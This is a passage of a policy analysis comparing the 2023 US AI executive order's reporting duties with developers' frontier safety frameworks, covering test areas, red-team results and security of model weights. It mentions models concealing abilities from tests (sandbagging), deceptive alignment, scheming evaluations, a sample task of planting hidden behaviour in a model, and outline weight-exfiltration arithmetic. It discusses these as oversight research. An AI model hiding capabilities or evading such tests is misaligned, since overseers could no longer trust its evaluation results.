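Better methods would make the tests due earlier. If the developer had doubled its efficiency since the previous model, the new model would reach a fourfold rise in effective compute after 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic's test would move from 9 December to 20 October, and Google DeepMind's sixfold test would fall due in mid-November. The dates of the notices to BIS would not change, because BIS counted raw operations.

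The frameworks also measured growth from a developer's last tested model, while BIS used a fixed threshold. A company that went from 2 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁴ operations would have to run a test under Anthropic's schedule but would not have to notify BIS. One that went from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ would have to notify BIS, but the increase would be too small to require a test under any of the three compute schedules. The framework schedules were therefore better at catching sudden improvement at a small company, while the proposed rule was better at keeping track of the largest projects.

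### Anthropic's promise to notify the government

Anthropic's second policy took effect on 15 October 2024, four days after BIS stopped taking comments on its proposed rule. Anthropic promised in the policy to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2, but did not name the agency, set a deadline or describe what the notice would contain.

In a footnote, Anthropic said it would "likely" share evaluation details with the government, instead of publishing them, if it kept training a model or deployed it only to a limited group without a public release. This came closer to the order's purpose, since officials could have learned about a model that the public had never seen. But Anthropic's statement was much weaker than a duty to report.

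Anthropic's main promise was to give notice of a dangerous finding, which would have come much later than notice of a planned run. Anthropic would first have had to test the model and write a report, and then its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would have had to decide what the results meant. Under the policy, Anthropic aimed to finish this within about a month of a fourfold rise in effective compute. In the worked example, that would be around 9 January, almost nine months after the first notice to BIS and four weeks after training ended.

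The later notice would also have been more informative. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show that the model was safely below a capability threshold. Officials who received a notice would therefore have known that the company could not rule out, for example, serious help with a biological weapon. The promise applied regardless of how much compute the model had taken to train, so it could have covered some efficient models that a compute threshold misses. The two kinds of notice would have worked well together, with BIS following a project from its planning stage and Anthropic alerting the government if the tests went badly.

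The condition for Anthropic's promise to notify the government was presumably met between October 2024 and February 2026. All its models were under ASL-2 in October 2024, and Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that ASL-3 protections were already in place when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

Anthropic also planned to approach the government if it ever weakened its safeguards because a competitor had gone ahead without equivalent ones. It would have acknowledged the overall risk and argued for regulation. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits the company to publicly acknowledging any such change. Either disclosure would reveal a decision to accept more risk, which a training notice or test result might not show.

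### From government notices to public reports

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, does not contain the promise to notify the government or a schedule of tests based on compute. Anthropic writes that it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy, and some state laws now require their own notices. Anthropic does promise in the policy to give policymakers recommendations on how to detect and respond to the most worrying routes to new chemical and biological weapons. That advice would concern threats in general, and Anthropic could give it without disclosing anything about a particular model.

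In place of the earlier notice, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its released models and some that it uses only internally. The company also promises a separate analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research.

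The table compares what each arrangement offered at three points in a model's life.

| Event | The order and the proposed rule | Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer plans a large training run | Notice to BIS up to six months ahead | No promise | No promise |
| Tests suggest that a model is dangerous | Results in answer to BIS's questions | Notice to the government if the model needs more than ASL-2 | Public analysis within 30 days for some internal models |
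| The developer releases a model | No separate notice | Public summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards | Public analysis if the model is significantly more capable |

Unlike confidential notices, the public reports let outside researchers check Anthropic's reasoning, and the arrangement does not end with a change of government. Williams and Freund welcomed the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before any release, and wrote that no other leading developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. But they also noted that the system still relies largely on Anthropic's own account of itself, and that the company decides what to leave out of the public version.

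A Risk Report does not have to mention a model that is still in training and not yet used inside the company. Anthropic could include one voluntarily, but developers have little reason to tell competitors what they plan to train next. BIS could ask for those plans because section 705 of the Defense Production Act protected the answers from disclosure. Of the order's reporting duties, notice of future training runs is probably the hardest to replace with voluntary publication.

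## Red-team results, in the order and in developers' frameworks

Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) of the order required a company that had developed a dual-use foundation model to give the government the model's results in "relevant AI red-team testing" and describe what it had done to meet safety objectives. The order left the standards for such testing to NIST. Until NIST wrote them, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

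This interim list probably lasted as long as the order did. NIST published draft guidance on misuse risks in 2024, but BIS still referred to the four subjects when it explained its proposed rule in the Federal Register that September.

NIST's guidance could have narrowed the duty in one respect. The interim wording covered red-teaming on the four subjects by any method, while the permanent wording covered testing "based on guidance developed by NIST", so a company that used its own methods might have argued that its results did not count. BIS avoided this problem in the operative text of the proposed rule by leaving out NIST and asking for the results of "relevant" testing.

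The order did not require any tests, so a company that ran none had no results to report. This gave developers a small incentive to test less, though it probably had little effect on the leading ones, which had already promised the White House that they would test their models.

A more practical weakness was that the order did not specify which version of a model to test. A chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests may give testers no help with a weapon, even though the same model would have helped them before that training. Anthropic warned in its 2023 policy that such refusals could produce false negatives. Under the order, a company could have truthfully reported that its testers got no help, and officials would not have known whether the model was unable to help or had been trained to refuse.

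### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made the testing promises in an agreement with the White House three months before the order. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments, beginning with internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of new models. The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the others then available. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

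The companies agreed to give significant attention to five areas in their red-teaming. The order's interim list includes four of them, in the same sequence and similar wording.

| July 2023 commitments | The order's interim list |
|---|---|
| Lower barriers to developing, designing, acquiring or using biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Lower barriers for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons |
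| Help with finding, exploiting or making operational use of software vulnerabilities | Discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of exploits |
| Effects of system interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
| Models making copies of themselves | Self-replication or propagation |
| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Not on the list |

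The order almost certainly draws on the commitments, which also help explain the most obscure item on its list, "influence real or virtual events". The phrase probably refers to tool use rather than propaganda, because the matching commitment is about tool use, such as a model operating a web browser or a machine. The order's general definition of AI similarly refers to systems whose decisions influence "real or virtual environments".

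In an update for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) wrote that outside testers had examined GPT-4 for the same four subjects before its release that March: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber risk, risks from tool use, and self-replication. The tests came before the commitments, and the White House may well have taken its list from what developers were already doing. However, OpenAI published this description in October, after the commitments, and may have arranged it to match them.

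The update also shows what red-team results looked like at the time. Testers put questions about CBRN weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the model alone was not enough to let someone build such a weapon, but that it could gather public, hard-to-find information and make it understandable to a non-expert.

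Outside security experts found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough for it to read at once, but it did poorly at building exploits for them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at this.

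Companies that signed the commitments had promised to test the models they released publicly, and the order made them report the results to the government. Other companies had made no such promise, and a model kept for internal use might have had no red-team results to report.

### The test areas compared

The table compares the dangers named in the order's interim list, its definition of a dual-use foundation model, the July commitments, and the first versions of the three leading frameworks. "Possible later" marks an area the developer mentioned as a candidate for future thresholds.

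| Area | Interim list | Definition | July 2023 commitments | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and radiological weapons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible later |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Possible later |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
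| Tool use | Yes | No | Yes | Within other tests | Within other tests | Within other tests |
| Self-replication | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deception to evade human control | No | Yes | No | Possible later | Partly | Possible later |
| Persuasion | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Automated AI research | No | No | No | Possible later | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

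Biological weapons and cyberattacks appear in the order and in all three developers' frameworks. Self-replication is in all three frameworks but not in the order's definition. No framework has a separate category for tool use, because developers treated it as part of other dangers. An AI system can hardly break into a network or rent a server without software tools.

The interim list omitted chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a company that found that its model gave serious help with a nerve agent would not have had to report the test. BIS could have asked about it under the proposed rule's category for other information.

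Section 4.1(b) of the order separately told the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, among others. Developers could not have tested thoroughly for nuclear weapons knowledge on their own, since governments classify much of it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly set thresholds for biology but not for chemical, radiological or nuclear risks, although the company was already evaluating its models for those risks outside the framework.

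Even where the order and a developer's framework cover the same risk area, they can differ on what it includes. The order asked for results on discovering software vulnerabilities. OpenAI left discovery out of its lowest grade of cyber risk, reasoning that the harm comes from building an exploit and using it against a target. A model that was good at finding bugs but poor at exploiting them could therefore have produced a result that OpenAI had to report but considered unimportant.

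OpenAI itself added persuasion. The company feared that a very persuasive model could affect elections or help someone extract secrets. OpenAI's highest grade was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. About 70% of entrants in a contest announced in OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* emphasized that the company's models could make malicious actors more persuasive.

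Automated AI research is the more serious omission from the order. OpenAI would have rated a model "critical" if it could do this research entirely on its own, for example by finding and confirming a change that doubled training efficiency. Google DeepMind set one threshold for a model that could make algorithmic progress about three times faster if a leading laboratory used it widely, and a higher one for full automation. A developer whose model reached either threshold could soon have built much more dangerous models, but the interim list would not have required it to report the finding.

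Deception was in the order's definition but not on its list of red-team topics, and developers' frameworks at the time barely covered it either. OpenAI placed its deception tests under persuasion, and Google DeepMind listed misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against people, as future work. Anthropic pointed out that a more advanced model might be aware enough to conceal its abilities from some tests. If a model did that, its developer could in good faith send the government a falsely reassuring report.

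### What followed from a bad result

The order attached no consequences to a bad red-team result. A company could have reported that its model gave substantial help with a biological weapon and released it the next day, though officials might have tried to dissuade it or looked for other legal powers. In their frameworks, by contrast, developers promised safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold.

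Anthropic's most precise threshold was for autonomy. Its 2023 policy describes five sample tasks that would each take a skilled person roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a simple self-spreading program (a worm) for practically undefended machines on a test network. Another was to plant a hidden behavior in a small open model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

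The threshold was lower than it sounds. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It had to pass three of five tasks, so if the chances were the same for each task and independent, such a model would have reached the threshold about 77% of the time. Anthropic wanted an early warning, and expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time.

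Anthropic had no comparable figure for weapons. It planned to work with outside experts to identify which abilities would significantly increase the danger, and then to design tests for them. If a model reached the warning level on any test before the stronger protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyze the risk. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

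OpenAI graded each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. To find the worst case, it planned to test versions that had no safeguards and were fine-tuned for the misuse in question. It would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing one only if that risk was high or below. For CBRN weapons, a model reached medium if it gave existing experts meaningful help with a known threat. It reached high if it gave such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory university course in biology.

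If testers in mid-2024 had found that a model, before its safety training, could guide a person with one such course through making a known pathogen, the order would have required the developer to report the result and describe its safeguards. Under its own framework, OpenAI would have rated the model high, tightened security and held back the release until safeguards reduced the risk to medium. Anthropic would have paused training unless its stricter security was already in place. Before a release, it would also have had world-class experts spend at least many dozens of hours trying to get dangerous help from the model with its safeguards on.

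Google DeepMind's framework was less firm. The company would write a response plan and, if its safeguards were not ready, would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. It aimed to have the framework working by early 2025, so even these steps might not have applied yet in mid-2024.

The promises in the frameworks were stronger than anything in the order, but each developer wrote its own thresholds, judged whether its models had reached them, and could change the rules. An official with a company's published framework and the test results it reported to the government could have checked whether the company was following its own policy. The order did not direct anyone to make that comparison, and confidentiality would have prevented BIS from publishing what it found.

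### Confidential reports and published summaries

BIS promised to keep companies' answers confidential, while the July commitments called for public reports on all significant new models. These would cover each company's safety evaluations and the results of its adversarial testing. The White House accepted from the start that companies could leave out dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to publish.

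Anthropic promised to publish its red-team results after deployment where possible. OpenAI's framework provided for independent third-party audits and for government access to new models to deepen the red-teaming. Google DeepMind was still "exploring" whether to alert outside bodies when a model reached a threshold. By October 2023, OpenAI was also working with the Frontier Model Forum on a confidential way to disclose dangerous capabilities to other AI laboratories.

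OpenAI's GPT-4o System Card, a public safety report from August 2024, shows what this looked like in practice. OpenAI published it about three months after launching the model, and gave these ratings under its Preparedness Framework:

| Category | Rating | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Solved 19% of hacking challenges at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level |
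| Biological threats | Low | Did not help enough with creating a biological threat to reach medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Text was more persuasive than human writing in 3 of 12 cases, but not overall |
| Model autonomy | Low | No successes in 100 trials of autonomous replication tasks |

OpenAI used the highest of the four category ratings as the model's overall score. GPT-4o was rated medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories, so its overall score was medium, the highest level at which the framework allowed a release. The order's interim list did not cover persuasion.

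The card also describes outside testing by Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive AI. Apollo examined whether GPT-4o could scheme against its developers or users and thought it unlikely that the model was capable of catastrophic scheming. OpenAI published this finding although neither the interim list nor its own framework had a separate category for deception.

A card like this lets researchers compare models and question a developer's methods. But readers cannot check whether the biological rating was right without the testers' questions, the model's answers and some knowledge of what an attacker would find difficult. The order's confidential reports could have included such material, though OpenAI would probably not have had to report GPT-4o, since BIS believed in September 2024 that virtually all models in use were below the computing threshold.

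Officials could also learn about dangerous capabilities through voluntary testing agreements, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST.

### Whether the order shaped the frameworks

There is little evidence that the developers were responding to the order, although their frameworks cover many of the same dangers and two of the three appeared after Biden signed it.

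Anthropic published its policy six weeks before the order, so it cannot have copied the final text. It credited the responsible scaling idea that Paul Christiano and ARC's evaluation team were developing, along with "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US. It also said its measures for current models overlapped substantially with the July commitments. Anthropic may have known what the White House was considering for the order, but the policy does not refer to it.

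OpenAI named the four categories of its framework (persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN threats and autonomous replication) in *Frontier risk and preparedness* on 26 October 2023, four days before Biden signed the order. It published the framework in December, seven weeks after the order, and kept the categories under slightly different names. OpenAI presented the framework as one way of meeting the July commitments and acknowledged other organizations' work on responsible scaling policies.

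Of the developers' frameworks, Google DeepMind's is the most likely to show the order's influence, because it was published more than six months later. Its biological threshold covers help given to a "non-expert", a term that also appears in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. But in a footnote on its sources, Google DeepMind cited a UK government paper on frontier AI safety and the work of METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, not the order. Concern about amateurs with biological weapons was also common by then. For example, OpenAI's framework had a grade for people with only basic training.

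The July commitments are a more likely common source, since all three developers had signed them and the order's drafters evidently used them. METR is another, since its small group of specialists had worked with all three developers on what to test for. As part of ARC, the group had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI and advised Anthropic on its policy, and Google DeepMind thanked METR for its expertise.

The order could still have influenced developers in ways that their frameworks do not show. It may have led executives to take testing more seriously, or led a company to keep a test it would otherwise have dropped. A company might also prefer to describe its safety work as voluntary, so the lack of any credit to the order is only weak evidence that it had no influence.

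Drafts of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks from before and after 30 October 2023 would show whether anyone changed the test areas in response to the order. Correspondence between the companies and the White House would show who first suggested the areas. Comparing the answers to BIS's January 2024 survey with older test records would show whether companies had started new tests on the order's four subjects. If developers outside the United States chose the same areas at about the same time, without any duty to report to BIS, the order was probably not the reason.

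Changes made after the revocation are less useful as evidence, because some brought developers' frameworks closer to the order and others moved them further from it. On 4 February 2025, two weeks after Trump revoked the order, Google DeepMind (2025) added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developers', to its framework. The order had named deception as a danger. In April 2025, OpenAI gave less prominence to self-replication, which had been on the order's interim list.

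Legal influence is clearer in more recent documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements, naming California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Williams and Freund note that developers' voluntary frameworks had served as a foundation for the California and EU rules, so the influence went both ways. The order probably developed similarly, with officials turning what companies already did into reporting requirements.

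### How the test areas have changed

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists three "tracked categories" with established safety procedures: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

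OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a group of "research categories", for which it was still developing threat models and tests. The group also includes nuclear and radiological risks, the undermining of safeguards, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging, a problem Anthropic had raised in 2023, directly affects how far anyone can trust red-team results.

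OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It now addresses the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revision's clearer categories and emphasis on new threats such as autonomous replication, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk.

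The law has since brought manipulation back into OpenAI's published policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, both of which the EU code treats as serious risks. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

Anthropic also began to put more weight on automated research. Anthropic (2024) set capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and for autonomous AI research and development, in place of the original threshold for self-replication. The current policy, in force since July 2026, also treats sabotage by AI models as a risk that can require a new public analysis.

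Of the order's four interim subjects, biological weapons and cyberattacks have best retained their prominence in developers' frameworks. Self-replication has become less prominent, while automated research and deception have become more so. Any fixed list from 2023 would have needed revision within about 18 months. This supports the drafters' decision to leave the permanent standards to NIST, assuming NIST would have kept them up to date.

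The most alarming published result came later, in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model called Astra. In the 2023 framework, "critical" described a model that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software without human help. OpenAI based its conclusion on internal evaluations and expert assessments.

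The company reached that conclusion only the night before it told the public. Under the proposed rule's quarterly reporting, the same finding could have taken weeks or months to reach the government. BIS might have learned much more about the tests, but the public would have learned nothing from the reports.

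## Protection of model weights, in the order and in developers' frameworks

Section 4.2(a)(i)(B) of the order required companies to report who owned and who held the weights of any dual-use foundation model, and what measures protected those weights. The order's text in the Federal Register set no minimum standard for those measures, so a company that kept its weights on an employee's laptop could have complied by reporting that. According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, researchers at AI developers sometimes still stored weights on their own hardware and laptops.

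The order also did not specifically require companies to report whether their defenses had ever failed. A thief who copies the weights arguably "possesses" them, so a company might have had to report any theft it knew about. But under the proposed rule it could have waited for BIS's next round of questions, which might have come more than three months after the theft.

In the Federal Register, BIS justified its cybersecurity questions mainly by the risk of sabotage, but theft is the better reason to ask about weights in particular. The original model still works after someone steals a copy of its weights, and the harm comes from what the thief does with the copy.

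### Why theft defeats other safeguards

Most safeguards on a commercial model work only where the developer controls the computers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes several that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Separate AI models screen users' requests and Claude's answers for help with biological weapons. Slower systems check past conversations, and staff aim to fix newly found weaknesses within days or weeks.

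A thief who runs the weights on other hardware escapes all of this. Anthropic was especially worried about long series of exchanges, because making such a weapon involves many difficult steps that often go wrong. Someone with stolen weights could ask as many questions as they liked without being monitored.

Anyone who obtains a model's weights also gets the effects of its training to refuse dangerous requests, but this training offers little protection. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic judged that someone could almost certainly remove it for less than 1% of the cost of training the model, or under $1 million for a $100 million training run.

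The most detailed public study of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024). It compared the costs of making and running a model, citing estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

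### How ownership and possession come apart

A developer usually keeps more than one copy of its weights. RAND considered five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organization that runs the model independently. In the last setting, the developer may own the weights while the customer holds them. A cloud company can also hold a developer's weights when it hosts a model and sells access to it.

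Two early leaks began with people outside the developer, a risk that a report covering only the developer's own offices and data centers would have left out. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked one of its models.

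In 2023, Anthropic promised that its contracts with distribution partners would bind them to the same or similar safety measures. By May 2025, it required partners to have equivalent security controls, including protections against insiders, access logs, and simulated attacks on their systems.

The order was less clear about who had to report on a partner's security. The duty fell on companies that developed models or intended to, so a cloud company that only hosted them did not have to describe how it protected the weights. The developer would have had to find out and report it. But cloud companies that also develop models, such as Amazon and Google, might have had to report on the weights they held for other developers as well as their own, because the order referred to "any" dual-use foundation models. BIS could then have compared the host's account with the owner's. BIS's proposed rule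 repeated the order's wording without settling the question.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SLs) according to which attackers a system could probably withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

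| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through restricted software, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat program |
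| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, processing in protected hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, key equipment made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |

RAND also recommended independent layers of defense, so that an attacker who broke through one would still face the others. It called for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

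The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that anything could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

RAND did not intend its lists as a compliance standard. A developer can reach the same level of protection with different measures, or adopt every measure on a list and still have gaps in its security.

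### What a useful report would have contained

A company could have told BIS that it encrypted its weights, logged all access and required multi-factor authentication, but all three measures belong to SL1, which RAND considered sufficient against only the most trivial attackers. To judge the answer, BIS would have needed to know which attackers the company expected to stop.

A useful report would probably have started with a list of every copy of the weights, because a forgotten copy on a research server can undo the protection of all the others. It would then have given the number of people who could read or copy the weights and the approvals they needed. BIS would also have wanted to know who had tested security for the company by trying to break in, and how far they got.

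The speed at which data can leave the system also affects how long it would take to steal the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. An intruder could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, the copy would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing. The slower connection could still send users about 1.25 million characters of text per second. Real services send out other data too, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would seriously interfere with legitimate use.

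An attacker can also sometimes approximate a model by sending many questions to the company's public service and training another model on the answers. RAND treated this as a form of weight theft, so a company's description of how it protects its weights should include its limits on queries per account.

RAND published its report between BIS's January 2024 survey and the proposed rule in September. The rule did not refer to the report, though BIS could have asked each company which of its security levels the company aimed for, which measures were missing and who had checked. Companies have good reason to keep such answers from the public, since a detailed account of their defenses would help an attacker. The answers were therefore well suited to confidential reports under section 705, if BIS could keep the reports safe.

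### The frameworks' first versions

In July 2023, the companies that made commitments to the White House promised to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". OpenAI repeated the phrase in its update for the UK AI Safety Summit that autumn. The promise required investment but no particular result, and it did not cover weights that a company had chosen to publish.

Anthropic was more specific in its policy that September. Under ASL-2, the standard for its models at the time, it would defend weights against opportunistic attackers. It would restrict access to employees who needed it for their jobs, control copies of the weights, train staff regularly and have outsiders review its security. Before training a model that needed ASL-3, it would make it unlikely that criminal groups and other non-state attackers could steal the weights, and expensive for states to do so. Employees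 would use the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and sensitive actions would require more than one person.

Anthropic based these measures on an unpublished draft of RAND's report. It promised that once the report came out, it would publish a fuller list of the measures in place.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had a single sentence on protecting model weights, in its list of safety baselines. To prevent theft, OpenAI would make sure that security was "appropriately tailored" to any model whose risk was high or critical before safeguards. OpenAI was right to use the risk before safeguards, since a thief can remove them. But the framework did not describe the attackers or the security measures, so an outsider could not have judged whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

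Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed security levels ranging from ordinary industry practice to much tighter restrictions on access to model weights. The company had not yet decided which level each capability threshold required, but planned to do so as it learned more about the risks.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When security tightens | Before training an ASL-3 model | At high or critical risk before safeguards | When a model reaches a capability threshold |
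| Standard | Theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states | None named | Graded levels, not yet matched to thresholds |
| Outside review | Promised for security | Audits promised, but not specifically of security | Under consideration |
| Who would learn the result | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, plus a public list of measures | No specific promise | Possible alerts to outside bodies |

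None of the three companies promised in its framework to tell the government how well it protected its weights. The order required companies to report this, but the requirement would have worked better alongside a framework like Anthropic's, because officials could have compared the company's actual measures with a standard it had set for itself.

### Openly released weights

A developer that publishes its weights may still own the model and attach a license to it, but people can copy the files from one another without returning to the original site. A company could have told BIS when and where it published the weights and how many downloads it counted, but it could not have listed everyone who had a copy.

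RAND excluded models with published weights from its recommendations, because securing particular copies is pointless once anyone can get one. Developers can still publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, which lets users check that their files are not a tampered version uploaded under the same name. This protects users but does not prevent misuse of the model.

The useful questions about an open model therefore have to be asked before release, including whether the developer's tests allowed for other people removing the safeguards. The order did not require a company to explain why it considered publication safe. Few open models would have raised the issue in 2024, since even Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used less than half the computing power that triggered a report.

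Section 4.6 of the order separately told the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. In July 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting such models at that point, but recommended that the government monitor the risks. Reports on open models before their release would have helped with that monitoring.

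Meta published its own Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, two weeks after Trump revoked the order. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and sorted models into three levels of risk:

- At moderate risk, Meta could release the model.
- At high risk, Meta would not release it, and would limit access to a core research team until safeguards had lowered the risk.
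- At critical risk, Meta would stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts.

Meta also promised to protect high-risk and critical models against hacking and theft, but named no security level. For critical models, it promised this only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The framework was stronger than the order in one important respect, because a bad result would prevent release. But Meta judged the results itself, and a mistaken release would be permanent because a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

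Anthropic had taken a stricter position in 2023, though it did not ban open release outright. It could publish the weights of an ASL-3 model only if expert testers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from the model, even after modifying it. Anthropic acknowledged that this test might be "difficult or impossible" to pass.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 security in practice

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding description of the security it planned for ASL-3. The plans included fake model weights to lure intruders, sweeps of its premises for listening devices, and an end to permanent high-level access to the real weights. On 22 May 2025, the company announced that it had put the standard into effect for Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had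 not yet determined whether the model needed the standard.

The accompanying report describes some of the more than 100 new controls. To access the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software. Anthropic also introduced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, a measure that RAND had placed at SL4. Anthropic expected these limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult.

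Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security. The actual figure was 5.2%, including staff in related roles.

Anthropic had also narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before the announcement, by changing a footnote in its policy. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders", the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

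This revision was important, though Anthropic called it minor. ASL-3 now required less protection against insiders than RAND's similarly named SL3, which is meant to withstand them. The rule requiring a second person's approval makes theft by such an employee harder, but Anthropic no longer had to show that its defenses would stop one.

The standard also did not cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such states' ability to do harm. This is plausible for a country that already has weapons experts, but less convincing if the country might pass the weights on to someone else.

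### Later revisions and outside checks

Google DeepMind matched its security levels to its capability thresholds in February 2025, this time using RAND's scale. It recommended roughly SL2 for its thresholds on weapons and cyberattacks, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The higher level makes sense because a thief could use such a model to build other dangerous models. OpenAI's revision that April listed specific security practices for highly capable models, including regular outside audits. Its 2026 OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework has a separate section on security risk management.

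When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It now recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could significantly help moderately resourced teams with expert backing to make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, or that could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic's own plan for the weapons threshold is to have protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the research threshold, it plans ambitious projects to explore better security, and it reported in April 2026 that it had launched them.

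Anthropic said it could not commit to the recommendations on its own, because a developer that paused to meet them might fall behind less careful competitors. The argument has some merit, and the company was open about the change. But the change means that Anthropic may train a model that it judges to need SL4 while protecting the weights below that level. A government that received reports from every developer could have seen whether competitors were in the same position.

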